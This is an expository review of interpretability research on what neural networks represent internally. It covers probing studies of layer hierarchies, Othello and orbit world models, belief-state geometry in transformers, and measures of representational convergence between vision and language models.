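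López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies and concluded that intermediate layers of language models often match brain activity best. In 22 of the studies, researchers fitted a linear map from activations to brain responses and measured how well it predicted those responses, so the clock objection applies here too. In one study, the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or reversed when researchers compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size.

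### Language models and the order of a grammar textbook

For language models, the early evidence of a hierarchy came from BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for several kinds of linguistic information. They gave each probe the activations up to some layer *l* and recorded the gain Δ(*l*) from including that layer. The average layer at which a task becomes solvable is then

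*E* = Σ *l* · Δ(*l*) / Σ Δ(*l*)

If accuracy rises by 10 points at layer 1, 5 at layer 2 and 5 at layer 3, *E* is (10 + 10 + 15) / 20 = 1.75. The tasks came out roughly in the order a grammar textbook would cover them: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, who did what to whom, and which expressions refer to the same thing.

This order depends heavily on the test sentences. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, confirmed the measurements but found that *E* also rises with the distance between the words involved. At any given distance, grammatical dependencies came earlier than name classification. But if the dependencies in the test data span nine or more words and the names only three to five, dependencies seem to come later. Varying the distances can produce 196 different orders of the seven tasks they studied.

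More recent studies of newer and larger models suggest that grammatical information persists through the layers rather than giving way to meaning. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for a word's base form and its inflection, which for "walked" are "walk" and the past tense. In English, linear probes identified the inflection with 90 to 100% accuracy at nearly every layer. Accuracy for the base form started at 80 to 100% and fell with depth, and in Turkish it fell from 95% to 25%.

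Li and Subramani also trained probes on randomly assigned labels, to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. For inflection, the real probes scored 40 to 60 percentage points higher than these controls, but for the base word they scored hardly any higher. The inflection result is therefore reliable, but the high early scores for the base word are weak evidence of how the model organises vocabulary. The later decline in those scores is also hard to interpret, because there are far more base words than inflections to choose from.

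*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) compared how DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, represents whole sentences. Some pairs shared a sequence of parts of speech, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Other pairs were paraphrases. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (nearest neighbours coincide), the grammatically matched sentences scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and their score dropped clearly only at the last layer.

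To separate the two kinds of information, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the activation vectors of many sentences with the same grammar, which cancels much of their meaning. They then removed the part of each sentence vector *x* that lies along this average *s*:

*x* − (*x* · *s* / |*s*|²) *s*

At the best layer, removing grammar from the sentence vectors cut a probe's accuracy at identifying the sequence of parts of speech from 85% to 10%, while the rate at which a sentence's vector led to its paraphrase rose slightly, from 85% to 90%. Removing meaning, estimated by averaging translations in six languages, lowered the paraphrase rate to 66% and left the grammar probe at 85%. The separation between grammar and meaning is only partial, because removing grammar made paraphrases less similar on the other measure. The sentences had at most ten words, and nobody tested how the removals changed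 the text the model produces.

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) finds a difference between layers without using a probe, and gives evidence about what information models use. It tests, at each layer, whether the angle between one token's vector and the others predicts the others' lengths. In the early layers of five models, words such as "the" and "was" tended to be "repelling magnets", which means that vectors pointing in a similar direction to theirs were short. Setting the vectors of these magnets to zero in BERT cut accuracy at labelling parts of speech from 91% to below 10% but spared tasks about meaning. Removing "attracting" magnets in late layers had the opposite effect.

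This seems to support the textbook order after all, but it is compatible with grammar being readable throughout DeepSeek-V3, because information can arise in early layers and remain available afterwards. Zeroing a vector early also makes it unavailable to every later layer, so the experiment doesn't show exactly where BERT uses the grammar. For the four newer or differently built models, Liu and colleagues report only the pattern in the vectors.

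Larger models also depart from a steady increase in abstraction across layers. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, trained probes on short texts such as "A church and organ". In a 28-layer Llama model, properties of single objects were easiest to read at layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects at layers 8 to 12, and four-part analogies at layers 10 to 15. In an 80-layer Llama model, the readability of relations and analogies peaked at layers 12 to 16, fell, and peaked again at layers 25 to 33. Bogdan suggests that two hierarchies may run in parallel, but has no settled explanation.

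A language model's later layers may not build on earlier results the way the curve units do. A transformer has no top-down connections, so its depth limits how many steps it can take in a row before it produces a token. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that deeper models generally score better. They also skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time while it processed maths problems. Skipping an early layer changed much of what later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the prediction of the next token but had little effect on other layers, and almost none on the processing of later tokens.

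Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token. They also expected harder problems to use more layers, since a later step needs the result of an earlier one, but found no relation. Most of the main experiments used only ten maths problems, so they could have missed rare uses of the late layers. Still, the conclusion agrees with *Layer by Layer* (2025), which reports that in nearly every task it tested, the activations of some intermediate layer were more useful than those of the last one.

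### Successive hypotheses or wider invariants

Constructivists can read a hierarchy as a series of hypotheses, each revising the one before. Tenney and colleagues give an example that fits this reading. For the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on BERT's early layers classify "toronto" as a place. At later layers, once the probes identify "toronto" as the thing that someone "smoked", meaning defeated, they classify it as an organisation, the sports team. In networks with top-down connections, such as Rao and Ballard's, the higher level also predicts what the lower level should contain.

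On the ecological view, later layers are sensitive to invariants of wider scope. In InceptionV1, the response of an edge unit in layer 1 depends on which side of the edge is dark, but the response of one in layer 2 does not. The late dog-head units respond whichever way the head faces. BERT first classifies "toronto" from the word alone, and later from a larger pattern that includes the verb.

The curve circuit, the savings from reuse and the order in which probes succeed fit both interpretations. Even the inhibition between left-facing and right-facing dog heads could be either competition between hypotheses or a way to make the two detectors more selective.

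An intervention on the "toronto" sentence could test whether BERT revises an earlier hypothesis to reach "team" or detects "team" separately. If it revises, the later state should depend on the earlier one. An experimenter could change the early activations until the probes classify "toronto" as "person" instead of "place", leave the information about the verb alone, and see whether the final classification shifts. If BERT still arrives at "team" directly from the words, the two classifications come from separate detectors of different scope. Tenney and colleagues only read the activations, so their example can't show which explanation is right.

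The layer-skipping results count against a chain of hypotheses in the second half of Llama, because layers that hardly affect one another are not revising one another's hypotheses. A constructivist could answer that the layers contribute separate evidence, since independent evidence adds up in the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule. To support this answer, researchers would have to show that what each layer adds corresponds to the strength of some evidence in the text.

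Networks with feedback connections allow another test of the constructivist and ecological readings. If a picture shows a car with one wheel covered, constructivists expect the higher levels to predict the wheel and activate lower units for its edges. They also expect this activity to disappear when the experimenter cuts the feedback connections. If the lower units respond only to what is visible in the picture, the ecological reading fits better. InceptionV1 has no feedback connections, so it can't be tested this way.

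The ecological reading also has difficulties. Relations between two objects peak twice in the 80-layer Llama, which should not happen if scope simply widened with depth. Metamers are another problem, because an image can contain the pattern a late layer responds to without containing a recognisable car. An ecological theorist can reply that such images don't occur in the network's normal environment, much as a swelling balloon is a rare exception for tau. The theorist would still have to describe the pattern that specifies cars in ordinary photographs and show that the late layer responds to it.

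## Whether networks track one hidden state or weigh several

The constructivist and ecological views differ most over inputs that are compatible with more than one state of the world. When an input is compatible with only one state, as when a list of board game moves determines where every piece is, a network can register that state without considering alternatives. But the first half of a sentence often leaves its grammar open. In such cases, constructivists expect the network to keep track of more than one possibility and adjust how much weight it gives each as evidence arrives.

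### A board that the moves determine

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc flips the opposing discs it traps in a line, so a square can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was a list of squares, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The error rate was 0.02% when the training data excluded all games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, so the model had not simply memorised games.

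Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were wrong for 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%. To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the intervention.

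The intervention worked equally well for boards that cannot occur in any legal game. The moves in a real game specify its board, in the sense used in ecological psychology, but no list of moves could specify the impossible boards. Later layers therefore use the activations as a stand-in for a board, even when no pattern in the input corresponds to that board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe is enough to recover the board state if it is trained to classify each Othello square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Their probe was up to 99.6% accurate. A black disc is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even turns. Recovering its colour therefore requires combining ownership with the turn in an either-or rule, which a linear probe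 cannot do. Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream changed the predicted moves as intended, with 0.10 errors per case.

The model has more than one way to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, they could often read the correct set of moves at an earlier layer than they could read the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Interventions on the model's representation of the board still worked late in the game, so the model seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

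In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) worried that the probes might have picked up spurious correlations. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for linear maps to align one model's activations with another's. The best alignments reached 99%, which they take as stronger evidence that the models learn the board. However, two models that had learned the same shortcuts would also align well.

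Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, dispute the claim about the board. When they trained an Othello model further to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board often had the same legal moves as the true one. They also gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one with random starting weights scored 0.71, so learning to play had not made the model any more likely to base new learning on the board.

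These results are compatible with the interventions. Li and colleagues tested how a trained model chooses its moves and found that it uses an internal board. Vafa and colleagues tested what the model generalises from when it learns something else, and found that the set of legal moves matters more than the exact board.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues applied the same approach to planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation.

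Newton's theory describes each system by a state, made up of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state and trained the model further on each. If the model worked from the Newtonian state, it should then have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. It often didn't, and it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

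They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. For five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, three of which did not involve distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had received the true state.

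In the force test, no model could work out the exact size of the force from the planet's positions alone. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. This doesn't explain why the formulas departed from Newton's law, though, because a model that used the law with a guess for the planet's mass would still have made the force four times weaker at twice the distance.

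In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the study asked whether models have moved from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they can. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the failure came from particular design choices. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. The tokens' vectors started out random, so those for neighbouring positions were at first no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the best linear readout of position from these vectors had an *R*² of only 0.86.

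Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, with continuous coordinates and noise added to the past positions, and varied how many past positions the model received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998, but the force with an *R*² of only about 0.9. With two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an *R*² of about 0.999 for the force.

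Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction because, for a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

For example, suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units where the acceleration at that distance is 1. The planet is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). Its acceleration points at the sun, so it is (−1, 0). The formula gives its position 0.2 time units from now as (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals. A model with 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

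Learning the ellipse fits the ecological view, because an ellipse is a pattern in the positions, while learning the force fits the constructivist view, because a force is a cause that does not appear in the input. The same architecture learned the ellipse when given a long context and the force when given a short one. The models with longer contexts also predicted better, so accurate prediction does not show that a network has inferred causes. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not test whether changing the force or the ellipse in the activations changes the predicted path.

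### Uncertainty in a two-state process

A complete list of Othello moves leaves no uncertainty about the board. To study uncertainty, researchers use hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between hidden states and produce a visible symbol at each step. Suppose such a process has two states, A and B, and stays in its current state with probability 0.8 at each step. It produces a "1" with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise produces a "0".

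An observer who starts with even odds and sees a "1" can apply Bayes' rule:

*P*(A | 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The process may then switch, so the probability that it is in state A at the next step is

0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 ≈ 0.69

This probability is the observer's belief state. (With more than two hidden states, the belief state is a list of probabilities, one for each state.) A second "1" raises the probability to 0.75, while a "0" in its place lowers it to 0.33. The order of the symbols also matters, so a network can't compute the belief state just by counting ones. The probability is 0.33 after "1, 0" but 0.57 after "0, 1", because recent symbols give more information about the current state.

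Any system that predicts this process as well as possible has to distinguish these cases. But it could do so without representing the hidden state, because the probability that the next symbol is a "1" follows directly from the belief *p*:

0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.7*p*

A probe that seems to recover a probability of 0.69 for hidden state A could just as well be picking up a probability of 0.68 for the next symbol. Prediction training already teaches the network to output the next-symbol probability, so the probe's result is weak evidence that the network also represents the probability of the state.

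### Belief states in activations

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers trained on the output of hidden Markov models. One process had three hidden states, so each of its belief states is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1. Each set can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the possible points form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the residual stream to the triangle reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern was not an artefact of the fitting.

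In a second process, different beliefs about the hidden state can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The process produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. Suppose an observer knows where a group of three begins and has seen its first bit. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the observer needs the first bit to predict the third.

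The transformer represented such cases differently. Distances between its internal states matched distances between the correct beliefs with an *R*² of 0.95, but matched distances between the correct next-symbol predictions with an *R*² of only 0.31. This is better evidence for belief states than the fractal, because it rules out the explanation that the activations encode only the next-symbol prediction. Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of all layers to find the pattern, because the last layer alone no longer contained distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next symbol.

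Later work has replicated and extended the result. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports the same kind of geometry in transformers and in recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a state forward. Networks with random weights did not show it. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compared transformers of 2 to 3 million parameters with exactly calculated posteriors. It presents the results as proof that transformers can perform Bayesian updates on well-defined problems, but they don't show how closely large models approximate those updates on ordinary text.

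The transformer does not reach its beliefs by updating them one symbol at a time. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined the attention part of small transformers trained on three-state processes. It starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each past symbol, and the corrections shrink with distance. In the two-state process, a "1" would add 0.19 and a "0" would subtract 0.23, and each further step into the past would multiply the correction by 0.6. The sums come close to the exact beliefs for some sequences and miss them for others:

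| Symbols seen | Exact belief in A | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0, 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The last sum cannot be a valid belief, because the process stays in state A with a probability of only 0.8. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the activations after attention deviated from the correct beliefs as their equations predict, and that the MLP then corrected them. The network ends up with nearly the right probabilities, but it calculates them from scratch at each position instead of updating the previous belief.

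Real text depends on many hidden states at once, such as its topic, grammar and tone. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes whose outputs were merged into a single token. A joint belief about every combination of states would need 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs, one per process, would need 10 in total. The trained network used about 10, even though it had room for more.

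Separate beliefs take fewer dimensions to represent than a joint belief, but they can lose information. If two hidden switches are certain to be in the same position, but nobody knows which, separate beliefs give each switch even odds of being on and omit the fact that they match. Even when the processes depended on each other like this, the transformers first learned separate beliefs and only gradually added dimensions. In these experiments, though, each belief corresponded exactly to a prediction of that process's next output, so the results show how the network arranges its predictive information but not whether that information is about hidden states.

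### Belief states in larger models and ordinary text

In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues studied Llama 3.2, which Meta trained on ordinary text. They gave it long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and recorded its predictions for the next number. After about 100 numbers, the predictions had roughly the right mean and spread. The model's activations lay along smooth curves, one for changes in the mean and another for the spread.

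In another test, the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest a mean of 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. The model's average prediction soon moved to 700, but its predictions became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Sarfati and colleagues interpret the wider spread as uncertainty about what the data represent.

The model therefore revises its forecast, but the forecast's spread is an ambiguous sign of doubt. After 1,000 numbers, an ideal observer would know the mean to within about 100 / √1000 ≈ 3, but would still predict numbers with a standard deviation of 100 because the source itself is that variable. The extra spread after the switch could mean that the model gives some weight to each of two sources, or that it fits one very broad source to mixed data. Separate peaks near 300 and 700 in the forecast would favour the first explanation, and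 a single wide peak would favour the second.

Interventions confirmed that the activations control the forecast. Moving them in a straight line from the state for 300 towards the state for 700 gave a forecast centred on 500 but much too wide. Moving them along the curve between the two states kept the spread close to 100. The interventions changed only the last layer, so they don't show that the model uses a belief about the source in any earlier step.

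Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested whether a transformer forms beliefs about a hidden state behind text that reads like ordinary English. While a language model wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions from a sparse autoencoder. At each token, the active direction switched with probability 0.05 to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on the text alone.

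A linear readout of the smaller model's activations matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an *R*² of 0.49. The readout identified the active direction for 58% of tokens, compared with 76% for the ideal observer, which was given exactly how each direction changed the writing. But a control model scored almost as well, with an *R*² of 0.41, even though its training text switched between all eight directions at random and so contained no ring to learn. Most of the match must therefore come from recognising the style of recent text. The two models performed the same before the first switch in a document, when knowledge of the ring doesn't help. The 0.08 difference in *R*² is the evidence that the smaller model also uses what it learned about how the hidden state changes.

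### Sentences that invite a wrong first reading

Most readers of "While Anna dressed the baby spat up on the bed" first think that Anna dressed the baby. The word "spat" shows that the baby is the subject of a new clause and that Anna dressed herself. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. A language model that has read as far as "the baby" has to predict the next word while both readings are still possible.

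*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to find the features that determine which continuation a model prefers in ambiguous sentences. Most of the active features supported one reading, but some supported the other. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the models give weight to both readings at once. This fits the constructivist view better than the view that a model detects a single grammatical structure and discards the rest.

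It is also compatible with a simpler mechanism, in which nothing inside the model compares the two readings. One feature might respond to verbs that usually take an object, and raise the probability of words that could follow an object. Another might respond to sentences that begin with "while", and raise the probability of a new main clause. The output would then reflect both readings. To show that the model weighs them, researchers could strengthen the features for one reading and check whether the features for the other weaken, as they should if the readings compete for a fixed total of probability.

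It is less clear whether models revise a reading. A transformer can't change its activations at "the baby" once it reaches "spat", so it can at most build a different reading at the later word. If it then used that reading to answer "Did Anna dress the baby?", the features that guided its predictions should also affect the answer. Hanna and Mueller found that the models don't reuse those features for follow-up questions. The models therefore don't use the reading that guides prediction every time the sentence's meaning matters.

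### Ambiguous figures

Some drawings can be seen in two ways, and no further evidence will settle which is right. The Necker cube, an outline of a wire cube, can seem to face down to the left or up to the right, and another drawing can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. People see one version at a time, and after a while what they see often switches to the other. Psychologists call this multistable perception.

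Constructivists regard multistable figures as strong evidence that vision involves inference. The drawing stays the same while the percept changes, so they argue that the light alone can't determine what people see and that something in the viewer must be interpreting it. In *Embedded seeing-as*, Orlandi (2011) finds it curious that interpretation is supposed to explain both why people usually see one stable scene and why they sometimes don't. Orlandi argues that an account of vision without inference explains multistable figures equally well and with fewer assumptions.

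Orlandi compares such vision to a fire alarm. An optical alarm sends out a beam of light and sounds when smoke scatters some of it onto a sensor. It works because fires usually cause smoke and smoke scatters light, but it doesn't contain either fact as a premise. Similarly, a visual system could rely on objects usually being rigid without storing that fact. On this account, an ambiguous drawing is one that the visual system is sensitive to in two ways, and neither percept is the conclusion of an argument.

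An image classifier can't reproduce the switching, because the same picture always gives it the same activations, but it could respond to both readings at once. In 2024, Artemis Panagopoulou and colleagues tested twelve models that handle images and text on 29 ambiguous pictures. Most of the models strongly preferred one reading, and rewording the question affected the answers more than changing the picture's brightness or tint. These results describe only outputs, so a model that always answers "duck" may still have active features for a rabbit.

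Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because activity that fits two readings may not represent both as possibilities. The philosopher Ned Block made this point about human vision in 2018. Cells in the visual cortex that respond most to vertical motion also respond somewhat to horizontal motion, yet clearly visible vertical motion doesn't look at all horizontal. Block concluded that Bayesian models of perception can succeed even if perception doesn't represent probabilities.

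### Whether a stored probability is a hypothesis

Orlandi's fire alarm can be adapted to the two-state process by giving it a dial that rises with the amount of smoke and falls slowly when the air clears. The reading would go up and down much as the belief in state A does. An engineer could calibrate the dial to show the correct probability of fire, but it would still be an instrument that responds to smoke. If a network's activation of 0.69 does no more than this, we can describe it fully as sensitivity, without calling it a hypothesis.

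The process with the matching bits is harder to treat this way. There, the transformer distinguishes situations that call for the same next prediction but imply different things about later symbols. It also groups together different sequences that imply the same future, which a simple trace of recent input would not do. This is close to what constructivists mean by estimating a hidden cause. Orlandi could accept the result and reply that training has only tuned the network to the statistics of its input.

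The test suggested for the shadow unit's prior would also show whether a network uses a stored probability as a hypothesis or just holds a well-calibrated number. If an experimenter changes the probability, the network should combine the new value with further evidence as Bayes' rule requires. The Othello interventions met a similar standard, but for a board state that was certain. The evidence for belief states comes mostly from linear readouts rather than interventions.

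A recurrent network trained on the two-state process would allow a clean test, because it has to calculate each new state from the last one. After one "1", the probability it assigns to state A should be 0.69. An experimenter could change that to 0.33 and then show the network another "1". If the network uses the stored number as a probability, the next one should be 0.61 instead of 0.75. The same change should have little effect on later positions in the kind of transformer Piotrowski and colleagues describe, because each position calculates its own probability by adding up the evidence from the symbols again, without revising an earlier one.

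## Whether different networks converge on the same structure

Suppose one network learns from photographs and another from text. If both detect structure that exists in the world, as the ecological view holds, they should arrange things in similar ways, with cars close to lorries and far from cats. Constructivists can expect the same result, because hypotheses about one world should become more alike as the evidence for them grows. Agreement would therefore not decide between the two views. Lasting disagreement would be a problem for both, since it would suggest that a network's internals depend more on its design and training than on anything outside it.

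### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different designs, data and objectives are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality" as they grow. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that large networks recover the reality that produces them.

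Different networks may converge on the same structure because far fewer solutions work for a thousand tasks than for one. Larger networks also have a better chance of reaching the best solution, if there is one, and training tends to find simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. But if the simplest solution were wrong about the world, these pressures might lead all the networks to the same error.

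The formal argument of Huh and colleagues does connect convergence to the world, but only to an idealised one. In this world, each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same picture or the same sentence. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best such network gives observations *a* and *b* activation vectors whose dot product equals, up to a constant,

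PMI(*a*, *b*) = ln [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of *a* and *b*. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. If cars and roads each make up 10% of events, and 3% of nearby pairs consist of a car and a road, the dot product is ln(0.03 / 0.01) ≈ 1.1. Counting the words "car" and "road" would give the same percentages as counting the pictures, so a network trained on either would learn the same dot products, and hence the same distances.

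The proof fails if red cars and blue cars both produce the sentence "a car", because the text then lacks a distinction that the pictures contain. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and also question how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that in such cases the networks can agree only to the extent that pictures and text share information.

Researchers have found evidence of convergence in real networks by joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small learned map. The combined network often still works, even when it joins a vision model to a language model. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks had more similar representations than the weak ones. In their best-known result, which used photographs and captions from Wikipedia, the better a language model predicted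 text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the photographs.

### Two measures of agreement

A vision model's activation vector may be 768 numbers long and a language model's 4,096, so researchers can't compare the two directly. They compare how each network arranges a whole set of inputs. To calculate mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, one finds the *k* photographs whose vectors are closest to that of photograph *i*, then the *k* captions closest to its caption, and counts the items that appear in both lists. With *n* captioned photographs,

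overlap = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*₁(*i*) ∩ *N*₂(*i*)| / *k*

where *N*₁(*i*) and *N*₂(*i*) are the two lists. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 photographs and 10 neighbours. Their highest score was 0.16, so even the best pair of models shared only 1.6 of the 10 neighbours on average. If the lists were unrelated, each neighbour in one would have a 10/1,023 chance of being in the other, and the score would be about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

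Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the inputs at once. For each network, one subtracts the average activation vector from every vector and then takes the dot product of every pair of inputs. This gives two tables, *K* and *L*, with *n* rows and *n* columns. The score is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

It equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other. Rotating or rescaling either network's activation space makes no difference.

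The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose one network gives each input a single number: cat 0, dog 1, car 10, lorry 11, rose 20, tulip 21. Another network swaps the animals and the vehicles, so car is 0, lorry 1, cat 10 and dog 11, and leaves the flowers unchanged. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for *k* = 1 is perfect, but the CKA is only 0.25 because the groups are in a different order.

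### Agreement that arises by chance

Unrelated networks can also get high CKA scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the chance score rises with the width of the networks, meaning the length *d* of their activation vectors. In a wide network, random vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so the largest entries in the table are the dot products of each input's vector with itself. These entries lie on the diagonal of both networks' tables, which makes the tables similar even when the networks are unrelated. For activations that are pure noise, the chance score is roughly *d* / (*n* + *d*). With *n* = 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.11 for a width of 128 and 0.80 for a width of 4,096. Real activations are less random, which lowers these values, but wider networks still score higher by chance. The chance score for nearest-neighbour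 overlap is *k* / (*n* − 1) at any width.

Depth inflates both measures. Researchers rarely know which layer of one network to compare with which layer of the other, so they usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Networks with 12 and 32 layers have 384 pairs that could match by chance, while networks with 24 and 80 layers have 1,920. Since stronger models tend to be wider and deeper, scores could rise with ability even if the networks were not converging.

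Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test. They shuffle the captions so that each photograph has a random partner, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the highest. After at least 200 shuffles, they set a threshold *c* that unrelated networks exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

max((*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), 0)

where *s* is the best score with the correct captions. Perfect agreement still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0.

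One study measured the similarity of representations in 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned photographs, and then calibrated the scores. Calibration reduced the correlation between centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A variant of CKA that counts only similarities between close inputs showed no agreement after calibration, so the networks seemed to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

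Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge only on which inputs are near each other. They present it as a refinement, because networks that agreed on every distance would also agree on every neighbour. It is a much weaker claim, as the example of the six animals, vehicles and flowers shows.

### Larger test sets and spanning trees

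If a set of 1,024 photographs contains only a few cars, they will be one another's neighbours in almost any sensible arrangement. In a set of millions, a vision model might place a car next to others in the same pose, while a language model might place its caption next to captions about the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still agree on neighbours in sets that large. For one pair of models, the overlap between their 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million.

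An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the dense sets, so the larger number of candidates can't explain the whole fall. When Koepke and colleagues scaled the number of neighbours to 1% of the set, the overlap between vision and language models remained stable. They conclude that these models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

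Sparse captions could be responsible, since a short caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this on another set of photographs, with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. They then ranked all pairs of inputs by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. Agreement between vision and language models was 51 to 58% of the agreement between two vision models. For rankings within a single category, the figure was 77 to 85%, so the division into coarse and fine structure is less clear than their conclusion implies.

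Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend that Huh and colleagues reported continued in newer language models. It partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common-sense completion, but on tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer models scored higher without matching the vision models any more closely.

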